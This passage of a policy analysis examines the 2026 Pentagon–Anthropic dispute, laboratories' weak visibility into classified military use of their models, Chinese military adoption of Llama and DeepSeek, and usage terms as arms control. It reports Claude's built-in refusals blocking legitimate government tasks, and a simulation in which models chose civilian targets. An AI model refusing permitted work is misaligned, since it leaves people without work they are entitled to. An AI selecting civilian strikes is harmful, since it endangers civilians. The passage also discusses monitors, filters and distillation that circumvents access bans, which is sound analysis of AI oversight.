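On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the trade groups that had supported Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now faced more uncertainty about what counts as a risk. The Secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary, and a court can review that finding, but the September ruling suggests that the review will be light.

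The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take it up, because since 2018 it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on, and full-court rehearings are rare. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides had asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

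Until a higher court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. Lin's ruling stops agencies from carrying out Trump's wider ban and protects contractors that use Claude for unrelated business.

### Replacing Claude

US forces went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth declared Claude a security risk. They used Claude in the campaign and kept using it after the designation, according to Capacity, citing Reuters. Anthropic said it would keep supplying its models "at nominal cost", with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed.

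Some defense users told Capacity that replacing Claude could take up to 18 months. Staff had built it into software development, analysis and internal automation, so removing it meant retraining tools, rebuilding connections and rechecking the resulting systems.

They were too pessimistic about most of the work. Two-thirds of it had moved by June, and on September 10 Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. Counting from March 5, the 180-day limit ran out on September 1, so the Pentagon narrowly missed its own deadline. Michael expected to finish by October.

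The Pentagon switched quickly, but it has not published what the switch cost, how many staff hours it took or whether any work suffered. Michael's report that users preferred the replacements is some evidence that the loss was small, but he had also recommended removing Claude. The department could move that quickly partly because OpenAI's models were already approved for classified clouds. If no rival had been that far along, refusing Anthropic's terms would have been much harder.

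The government still wanted Anthropic's Mythos model, which the National Security Agency was using by April. Lin treated this as a sign that the government did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. It could also mean that some officials accepted the risk because the model was unusually useful.

### The cost to Anthropic

Anthropic lost its direct business with the Pentagon and its place on GenAI.mil. It also lost work from at least one other customer when a partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for a project with the US Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about the designation.

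The largest figures for Anthropic's lost revenue are forecasts. Anthropic estimated that if the full set of bans took effect, its revenue from defense contractors and related clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut the estimate, but Anthropic made it while seeking relief. Lin's injunction stopped the broadest bans after 27 days, so most of the forecast harm did not happen. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions in lost business and damaged its reputation ahead of a planned stock market listing. If that figure is right, most of the loss must have come from customers who left or stayed away despite the injunction.

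The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the bans. Still, the growth suggests that a fast-growing company could absorb the narrower penalty, exclusion from the Pentagon. A smaller laboratory that depended on defense contracts might not have survived the same refusal.

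## Can a laboratory see or stop a forbidden military use?

On classified networks, a laboratory usually cannot see a forbidden use and has few ways to stop one. The best evidence concerns Claude Gov. In her August order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin described Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of the model as "purely contractual". The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, including the prompts users typed.

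These findings rest mainly on a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Ramasamy had a motive to stress how little access the company had, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. But the government had an equally strong motive to contradict him and offered no evidence against his statement. The lack of access that answered the sabotage charge also means that Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was respecting the company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

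A laboratory has six possible means of enforcement:

| Means | What the laboratory can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Only what the customer, a contractor or the press reveals | Complain, renegotiate or end the agreement |
| Trained refusals | Nothing, unless users complain | Make the model decline certain requests |
| Filters and monitors | Flagged requests, if the records reach the laboratory | Block requests, if the filter has that function |
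| Hosting the model itself | At least the volume of use, and perhaps its content | Update the filters or suspend the service |
| Cleared staff on site | The work they help with | Advise users and report concerns to people with clearance |
| The next version | Whatever the customer's testers choose to share | Change the model's behavior, or decline to supply it |

### Contract terms

A contract can give a laboratory the right to object to a use, but the laboratory still has to find out about it. After the January 2026 operation in Venezuela, for example, Anthropic went to Palantir with concerns about Claude's part in capturing President Nicolás Maduro, according to press reports that the company submitted to the court and that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarized. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.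 Emil Michael wrote that it raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working.

Anthropic had few ways to learn how the military used Claude. One was to ask the integrator, and the Pentagon made that question part of its case for excluding the company, which gives other laboratories a reason not to ask.

The Pentagon may not know every use either. The appeals court in Washington accepted that Secretary Pete Hegseth could make "a clean break" with Anthropic and avoid a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each main contractor. The judges expected that inquiry to cause delay, expense and uncertainty. If the Pentagon would find it slow and expensive to list the uses, a laboratory with no access to the contractors' systems is very unlikely to manage it.

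The blogger thezvi reported in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that, during its failed talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon offered to affirm that it would monitor the system and keep the ability to override or disable it "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers considered those two words a loophole. Even without them, the Pentagon would have done the monitoring itself, and the quoted wording includes no duty to share the results with Anthropic.

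### The school in Minab

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The strike killed about 120 children. The Maven Smart System reportedly ran Claude at the time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

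Amodei's answer is consistent with the court record. To establish Claude's role, an investigator would have to find the prompts and answers about that building and trace how staff used them, but Anthropic cannot see those prompts.

Amodei also said that a person makes the final decision. If so, the strike probably did not breach Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, even if Claude contributed to it. But a laboratory also needs to know about mistakes in permitted uses. For example, a model might summarize an old record of a building without warning that it was out of date. The laboratory could try to train the next version not to do this, but only if the customer reported the mistake.

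### Trained refusals

Refusals are part of the model's weights, so they keep working on a network that the laboratory cannot reach. Anthropic reduced them in Claude Gov but did not remove them. Its complaint, as quoted by Özden (2026) in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, described the model as less prone to refuse work on classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. Özden noted that Anthropic also said Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. Anyone who holds the weights of an open-weight model, however, can remove its refusals.

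Refusals work best when a request's wording makes it plainly objectionable, but whether a request breaks one of Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon often depends on facts outside the conversation. An analyst might ask Claude to match two lists of phone locations. Claude cannot independently check whether the phones belong to foreign fighters or to people in Ohio, or how many similar searches were run that day. Similarly, a ranking of vehicles by threat could go to an officer who decides whether to fire, or straight to a weapon that fires by itself. Refusing every such request would make Claude almost useless for intelligence work, but accepting the user's description makes it easy to mislead. This is probably why Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means, even though it could shape what Claude declines.

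Refusals can also block legitimate work. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The best-documented case occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but its staff were using the commercial model. Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits malicious or was unhappy with the solution. Ramasamy testified that, apart from the talks about restrictions, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. There is therefore good evidence that refusals interfered with some government work, but much less evidence that they did so on classified networks.

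### A test of targeting decisions

A model can also go along with a task that it ought to decline. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested this at the Oxford Internet Institute with three commercial models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models acted as agents in 90 simulated crises set in three regions, choosing actions over several turns. Drinkall counted how often they selected civilian targets and "dual-use" targets, which have both civilian and military functions. He also scored how much civilian harm each model would accept, using a measure based on casualty estimates in military doctrine.

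All three models violated the principle of distinction, the rule in the law of war that forces may attack only military targets. Their breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns of the crises to 27.7 in the late ones. A tester who asks a model one question at a time could miss this increase.

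Newer models have since replaced all three, and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. A simulation also lacks the lawyers and officers who would review a real target. The results are still evidence that a laboratory cannot assume its standard training will make a model comply with the law of war in a military task. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. A command that picks the fastest or most agreeable model may be making that choice without realizing it. The Pentagon's proposal that OpenAI supply models with "minimal refusal rates" would have made the human reviewers even more important.

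### Filters and monitors

Claude Gov's monitor scores each prompt for risk but cannot block any, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. If an office ran thousands of prompts that looked like mass surveillance, the monitor might give each one a high score, and Anthropic would not know.

The scores might still help a government inspector or a court, if someone keeps them and knows to ask for them. That would be state oversight, without the laboratory's involvement.

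thezvi described a much stronger arrangement in early March 2026, relying partly on private sources. In that account, Claude Gov had outside filters that could refuse requests, and Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. Lin's order contradicts the point about filters, and her findings on prompts make the point about engineers doubtful. An engineer helping an office with its software might well see some of its prompts, so the account could contain some truth. But it appeared months before the order, and the sworn evidence, which the government did not rebut, is more reliable.

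A laboratory that can see the prompts also needs a definition of the forbidden use. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, suggested that a determined Pentagon lawyer could get around the surveillance wording in OpenAI's contract by arguing that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply persistence. A one-time search of purchased data for everyone in Tulsa who had a certain phone near a certain street on a certain day would then not count as either. Carson thought the wording would be an improvement if both sides acted in good faith. The same search could also come from an official looking for a kidnapper or from one compiling a list of worshippers at a mosque. Engineers could set a filter to flag every such search, but a person would then have to find out its purpose.

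### OpenAI's hosting, filters and staff

OpenAI says its classified agreement avoids much of this problem through cloud hosting, its own filters and its cleared engineers. When it announced the agreement, it said this setup would let it independently verify that nobody was crossing its red lines.

If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, the company can do two things that Anthropic could not. It can block requests with its filters, and it can change those filters without waiting for the Pentagon to accept a new model. The public excerpts of the contract do not show whether flagged prompts reach OpenAI's staff, how long anyone keeps them or who decides what happens next. The government blacked out the contract's section on system oversight, which might cover these points.

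The permission for "all lawful purposes" could also limit what the filters may block. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about wording because they believed a company that accepted all lawful uses could not legally design its safeguards to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. thezvi did not vouch for this legal view. If it is correct, OpenAI's filters can enforce only the restrictions in the contract, which are mostly narrower than its public red lines. If it is wrong, the filters may be a stronger limit than the contract, at least until the Pentagon objects, which the approval requirement in President Trump's June memorandum makes easier.

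Keeping the models in the cloud may also matter less than OpenAI suggests. thezvi reported that Anthropic considered the restriction unimportant because it expected any weapons use of such models to run in the cloud anyway.

A laboratory that hosts a model may still be unable to see how it is used. Google can run its models on its own air-gapped cloud, so it controls more of the technology than OpenAI does, but staff at headquarters cannot simply log in to monitor a system that is cut off from the internet.

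Engineers on site can see things that a filter misses. If they help an office connect a model to a database, they learn what the database contains and what the office wants from it. But they see only the offices they help, which may be the ones least likely to hide anything. Secrecy rules also limit whom they can tell. An engineer who noticed a forbidden use of classified data could report it to an inspector general or to cleared managers, but could not lawfully describe it to uncleared colleagues. The people at the laboratory who decide whether to end the contract might therefore receive only a vague warning.

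### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft cut off a military customer in September 2025, after journalists had done much of the investigating. In May, Microsoft had announced that its review, done with help from an outside firm, found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

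In August the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had stored a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in Microsoft and Unit 8200. Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

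Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave employees the first results on September 25. The investigators had examined the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's files, which Microsoft's privacy commitments protect. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI subscriptions held by a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

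Microsoft kept other contracts with the Israeli military, and Smith said the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region. The Guardian reported, citing intelligence sources, that the unit had moved its data out within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If that is accurate, Microsoft enforced its terms but probably did not end the surveillance.

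A host can therefore act without reading a customer's files, because bills and usage records may be enough to support an accusation. In this case they were not enough to alert Microsoft, whose earlier review had missed the problem. Anthropic was in a weaker position than Microsoft on the Pentagon's classified networks, because other companies hosted Claude there and would have held most of these records. Journalists also had leaked documents to work from, and any country can prosecute people who leak classified ones.

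### The next version

The government's strongest argument about Anthropic's power concerned future models. Anthropic told the appeals court in a filing that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on classified military networks, Newsday reported. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. Judge Gregory Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, saying that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios.

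Lin had also considered future versions, but thought the Pentagon could protect itself because it decides when to install a new model and tests each one first. Her argument works well for any single version, but the majority's works better over several years, because a force that rejects every update keeps a stable model while falling further behind.

Changing the next version of a model is a poor way to enforce a rule, however. It cannot stop a use that is already under way, and a laboratory that cannot read the prompts has to guess which behavior to change. The Pentagon's evaluators would probably notice if a new model refused something that staff did every day, and they could then keep the old model or turn to a rival.

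Withholding the next version is a clearer threat, but it works only if the customer has no good alternative. The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly, so the threat would have had limited effect. It would be stronger for a model with no close substitute, as Mythos seems to have been for the National Security Agency's cyber work. A laboratory that withheld such a model would also lose whatever influence it had over how the agency used it.

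Hegseth's 30-day rule increases the laboratories' influence. A military that adopts each new model within a month of its public release also adopts the laboratory's latest training decisions, and has less time to test for their effects. Buying from several laboratories reduces dependence on any one of them, but each still shapes its models through training.

The majority's reasoning could therefore apply to all of them. The legal definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", the judges wrote. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A laboratory that openly trains its next model to refuse a lawful military task may now lose its place in the Pentagon's supply chain, and doing so secretly would be the kind of sabotage the law was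 written to prevent.

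## Do the rules bind armed forces outside the United States?

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military intelligence chatbot they had built on Llama 2, one of Meta's open-weight models. Meta's terms prohibited using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Two of the researchers' three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Reuters brought the paper to wide attention that November in a report that Dawn published as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta’s Llama* (2024).

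### Llama in Chinese military research

The researchers further trained a fairly small version of Llama 2, with 13 billion weights, on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wrote that the resulting model, ChatBIT, outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not define performance or reveal whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. They hoped to extend it from intelligence analysis to strategic planning and command decisions.

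Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, said any PLA use of its models was unauthorized and contrary to its policy. Another spokesperson called the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of Llama irrelevant, given China's own spending on AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that 100,000 records could achieve much when most models learn from trillions of fragments of text. Her comparison probably understates Llama's value to the researchers, because Llama 2 had already been trained on an enormous amount of text and fine-tuning normally needs far less.

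Meta said it took measures to prevent misuse, but it has few ways to enforce its terms on a model that anyone can download. Its objection had no obvious effect on the researchers. On December 13, 2024, six weeks after the Reuters report, one of the researchers, Geng Guotong, applied with colleagues at the academy for a patent on software that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. The application lists Llama among the models the software could use, according to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future. Two months before that application, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had filed one for a method of processing satellite imagery, which also mentions Llama models repeatedly.

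Patents and papers are evidence of interest and experiment, and a patented system may never exist. Even so, Meta's prohibition did not stop Chinese military institutions from naming its model in public documents.

### Training on the answers of closed models

Closed models are harder to misuse in this way because the laboratory keeps the weights and can refuse a customer. But a user can still collect the model's answers and train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the use of distillation by military and security-linked researchers.

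In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. GPT-3.5 runs on servers outside the unit's control, so they apparently accepted some exposure during training to avoid it once the model was in use.

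Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for software that monitors social media. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not provide commercial access to Claude in China and that it looks for violations. It also warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. A distilled model also keeps working if Anthropic closes the account used to collect its training data.

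The American models named in these examples were small or already old, and some of the research did not depend on American models. In one case the defense technology university shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones. The practice is therefore better evidence that access bans can be evaded than that the PLA has copied the best American models.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in procurement records

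Chinese forces now have less need for Llama, because Chinese laboratories publish strong open-weight models. The best known of these laboratories is DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and Zhipu makes GLM.

The PLA wanted AI well before DeepSeek's R1. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 for technologies that support command, intelligence and targeting. R1 quickly changed which model buyers asked for. Haver found that PLA and defense-industry purchasing documents first named DeepSeek in February 2025 and contained more than 150 references to it by late May, though some of these came from the same documents. DeepSeek appeared far more often than Qwen or GLM.

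That October, Cheung and Lau (2025) reported in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months explicitly called for DeepSeek-based tools. The PLA's platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share of the total. Private firms won most of the contracts. They needed no deal with DeepSeek, because a contractor can download the weights and install them on its customer's machines.

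A separate Reuters review, carried by The Jerusalem Post, found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. Beihang University had filed a patent application for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms choose how to attack small, slow aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify that claim, and the speed matters little if the assessments are poor.

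The most recent records come from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, which published their report in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes these PLA notices:

- In October 2024 a buyer wanted Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network.
- In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command information system that could support work with both Qwen and DeepSeek.
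- In May 2026 it asked for comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax on a network without internet access, to develop software and AI agents.
- On July 2 it sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records.
- On July 10 it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practice on computer systems, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

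The committees found no case of the PLA using DeepSeek in a real operation. They reported with "moderate confidence" that a channel existed between Zhipu and a PLA cyber intelligence unit, because people associated with the unit had visited the company's headquarters several times. What the visitors discussed is unknown. In their foreword, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China argue that the government should restrict Chinese models further. The procurement notices are the stronger part of their case because they contain the buyers' own descriptions.

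### DeepSeek's ban on military use

DeepSeek once had a stricter rule than Meta's. Its model license (DeepSeek, 2023), which it later applied to its V3 model of December 2024, prohibits use "For military use in any way". The ban has no exemption for China's forces. It also covers models that others make by altering or distilling a DeepSeek model, and anyone who distributes such a model must include the ban.

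R1 came without this restriction. DeepSeek released it under the *MIT License*, a standard license that lets anyone use, change and sell the software for any purpose. DeepSeek (2026) released V4 on the same terms in April 2026. A PLA unit that runs R1 or V4 therefore does not break DeepSeek's rules, while one that runs the original V3 probably does.

Military users do not seem to have paid attention to the difference. Cheung and Lau report that experts at a PLA artillery academy discussed V3 as the better choice for small autonomous platforms because R1 is too large. The experts worried that V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Other PLA analysts worried about data leaks and opaque decisions. Cheung and Lau describe no concerns about the license.

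In an earlier example, the contractor TRS adopted a DeepSeek model in April 2024 as the base for its own and sold an intelligence version to customers including the PLA's National Defense University, according to its annual report. R1 did not exist yet, so the license with the military ban probably applied. TRS may have negotiated separate permission, but it has not described any.

DeepSeek would have trouble enforcing the ban even if it wanted to. The license reserves a right to restrict violators "remotely or otherwise", but that is useless against a copy on an isolated network. Chinese law governs disputes, and only courts in DeepSeek's home city of Hangzhou can hear them. A private company is very unlikely to sue its own country's armed forces there. A US State Department spokesperson alleged that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations.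 DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions, and the procurement records do not show whether the allegation is true, because a buyer can use the weights without DeepSeek's help.

Alibaba has published a usage policy, but Chae and colleagues found that neither the documentation nor the licenses of its downloadable Qwen models mention the policy. Most of these models come under the permissive Apache license. A court would probably struggle to hold a downloader to a policy that did not come with the download.

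### How quickly Chinese units asked for new models

The Pentagon measures its delay to the day a model becomes available on a network. Chinese records mostly mark the day someone asked for a model or published research on it, so comparing the two directly is misleading.

| Model | Public release | First military record | Time elapsed | What the record establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 in China | July 2023 | ChatBIT paper, June 2024 | About 11 months | A research prototype |
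| DeepSeek R1 in China | January 20, 2025 | Purchasing documents, February 2025 | 39 days or fewer | An intention to buy |
| DeepSeek R1 in China | January 20, 2025 | Report of hospital use, March 23, 2025 | 62 days or fewer | Use outside combat |
| A Gemini update in the US | Unknown | Availability on a Pentagon system | 4 days or fewer | Integration, by one official's account |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil in the US | Announced February 9, 2026 | Launch on August 31, 2026 | 203 days | Availability to staff |

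The reports on PLA hospitals offer the fairest comparison with the American dates. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, summarized a South China Morning Post report that PLA hospitals were using DeepSeek for treatment plans. The Independent's *China reportedly using DeepSeek AI model to support its military* adds that one hospital had authorized "embedded deployment" of the model. Chinese units therefore began using a new supplier's model within about two months, while the Pentagon took more than six months to add ChatGPT. Updating a model from an approved American supplier may still be faster than either.

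Open weights explain part of the speed of Chinese adoption. A hospital that already has suitable computers can install a model without negotiating usage terms or waiting for the laboratory's engineers. Publicity also mattered, because R1 was a national success and officials had reasons to be seen adopting it. The state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle "powered by DeepSeek" in February 2025, within weeks of R1's release. That is too little time to design a vehicle, so Norinco probably added the model to an existing design or had been working with an earlier DeepSeek model.

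Requests came quickly, but integration did not always follow as fast. Nine months after R1's release, Cheung and Lau still called the PLA's adoption "nascent" and pointed to shortages of computing power and training chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, which the United States has barred from export to China since 2022, and only 15 that mentioned Huawei's substitute. Haver found that the PLA and China's defense industry were probably prioritizing models they had trained further for intelligence work, and PLA researchers complained that they lacked enough suitable data for that. These limits resemble the American ones, except that the chip shortage comes partly from another government's export rules.

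### France, Britain and Llama's allied users

In January 2026 France's Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the country's leading AI laboratory. The agreement gives all the armed forces, the ministry's departments and several public research bodies access to the company's models and services. The software is to run on French infrastructure. The announcement emphasized control over data and technology and did not list any forbidden uses.

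Mistral also publishes many of its models under the Apache license, so French forces can use those without asking for an exception. The clearest public limit came from the state in 2019, when Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, ruled out letting fully autonomous machines decide to kill. A later minister could revise that position without consulting Mistral.

Britain has mostly made agreements with foreign laboratories. The government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, with the Canadian laboratory Cohere in June and with OpenAI in July. They cover the government broadly, not only the armed forces. The OpenAI memorandum lists defense and security among the fields where officials might use the company's models, alongside justice and education. It is voluntary and not legally binding, so it does not authorize or forbid any particular military use.

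Purchases follow under separate contracts. In September 2025 Google Cloud announced a £400 million contract with Britain's Ministry of Defence for a cloud cut off from the internet, partly to help share information with the United States. The contract is for computing, which the ministry could use with or without Google's models. When a British command uses ChatGPT or Claude, the published limits on that use are the companies' own policies, which allow exceptions for approved governments. Any exception Britain has negotiated would appear in its contracts.

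Meta's license offers a third arrangement, in which the 2024 exemption from its military ban also covered Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand but did not cover France until September 2025. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Science had published their Llama-based tool 15 months before the French armed forces had Meta's permission to build one. Exempted governments remained subject to the license's other terms, such as those against violence and discrimination. Meta cannot see how either allied or Chinese forces use downloaded copies.

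### Renting, downloading or building

A country's relationship with the laboratory affects both the limits on its forces and the speed at which they get new models.

| How a country gets the model | Who can impose limits | Who can withdraw it | What can delay a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents a foreign closed model | The laboratory, the cloud company and the laboratory's government | Any of the three, unless the country holds an isolated copy | Foreign launches, export rules and local security approval |
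| Runs an open-weight model | The license, if the user chooses to comply | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | New weights, chips, and staff to adapt the model |
| Has its own laboratory | The national government and, in principle, the laboratory | The laboratory or the government | The laboratory's progress, funding and chips |

A country that rents a foreign model depends on a foreign state as well as a foreign company. When the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, every user abroad lost the model for 19 days, including those in allied countries. A hosting company can also cut off a particular military unit, as Microsoft did in Israel in 2025. But a wealthy customer can sometimes avoid one supplier's rules by renting from another.

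Open weights remove that risk for the models a country already has, but they do not guarantee that better ones will follow. After R1, DeepSeek published incremental updates but no major new version until V4, 15 months later. In the meantime, PLA buyers who wanted more could adapt R1 themselves or turn to another laboratory. The May 2026 request for four model families looks like the same hedge the Pentagon made by buying from several suppliers. Future releases may also come on more restrictive terms. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee note that newer Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

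Commercial releases therefore influence the pace well beyond the United States. The surge in PLA requests after R1 is the clearest case, because a commercial launch redirected existing demand within weeks. But which launches matter depends on the country. A British command that rents ChatGPT waits for OpenAI and American officials, while a PLA unit can ignore an American launch until a Chinese laboratory matches it or researchers distill some of its abilities. France can keep to Mistral's schedule for work where control matters most. If Mistral falls behind, French forces will have to accept weaker models or rent stronger ones under foreign rules.

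## Do usage terms work as arms control?

Usage terms are a weak form of arms control. A customer can often replace a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and on classified networks the supplier can rarely check whether the customer follows its terms.

Arms control usually means an agreement in which rival states limit their weapons or how they use them. Each side accepts the limit partly because the other does. Usage terms involve no such exchange. When the Pentagon accepts a laboratory's ban, China's armed forces promise nothing in return. They can also run DeepSeek's recent models, which come with no ban on military use.

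### What a rule needs to restrain an armed force

An arms control rule has to meet five requirements:

- **Defined prohibition.** Both sides can tell whether a particular act breaks the rule.
- **Parties bound.** The rule covers everyone whose conduct matters.
- **Verification.** Someone other than the restrained party can check compliance.
- **Penalty.** Breaking the rule costs more than it gains.
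- **Durability.** A party cannot drop the rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes fairly close to meeting all five. Its 193 member states may not make, hold or use chemical weapons. Chlorine and many other toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so under the treaty a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner keeps it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Inspectors visit declared sites and compare what they find with the records. Syria joined in 2013, but investigators concluded that its air force used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018, and the other members suspended its voting rights in 2021.

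Like chlorine, a general-purpose model is dual-use, since the same model can translate a repair manual or rank targets. But a forbidden prompt leaves at most an entry in a log that the customer keeps, without the physical traces a factory leaves when it diverts tons of a chemical.

The grades below are rough judgments comparing usage terms with that treaty, US export controls and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

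| Requirement | Usage terms | Chemical weapons treaty | Export controls | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined prohibition | Partial: some clear bans, others tied to whatever is "lawful" | Strong: covers any toxic chemical without a permitted purpose | Strong: lists of products and technical thresholds | Weak: requires "appropriate" human judgment without defining it |
| Parties bound | Weak: only customers that sign | Strong: nearly every state | Partial: exporters and foreign buyers, but not US forces | Partial: the Pentagon only |
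| Verification | Weak on classified networks | Strong at declared sites | Partial: license records and spot checks | Partial: reviews inside the department |
| Penalty | Weak: the seller can end the contract | Partial: loss of rights, referral to the UN | Strong: fines and prison | Partial: internal discipline |
| Durability | Weak: either side can reopen the terms | Strong: no member has ever left | Weak: officials can lift controls within weeks | Weak: the department can rewrite it |

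Usage terms are strongest at defining what is prohibited. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was short and stood on its own, whereas OpenAI's version depends on existing rules. Usage terms may be weaker on penalties than the table suggests, because the heaviest penalty in 2026 fell on the company trying to enforce its limits, which lost the customer and received a security designation.

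Export controls can work quickly, as they did with Claude Fable 5, but they restrain other countries, not US forces. Some restricted goods also get through, since Chinese military researchers still mention barred Nvidia chips.

### How competition weakens the terms

A buyer accepts a restriction only if the value of the forbidden use is less than the cost of switching supplier plus the loss during the delay:

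*value of the forbidden use < switching cost + (monthly loss × months of delay)*

The result depends on the number of suppliers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a command expects the forbidden use to be worth $60 million over the life of a contract and loses $5 million for each month without a working model.

If the command has only one approved supplier, bringing in a rival takes 12 months, because the rival still needs security authorization and connections to the command's software. The new connections and staff training cost $40 million. Refusing the restriction would therefore cost $100 million in total, so the command accepts the restriction.

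When there are three approved suppliers with similar models, the command can switch in three months for $15 million because the rivals already run on the network. Refusing now costs the command only $30 million, so it switches.

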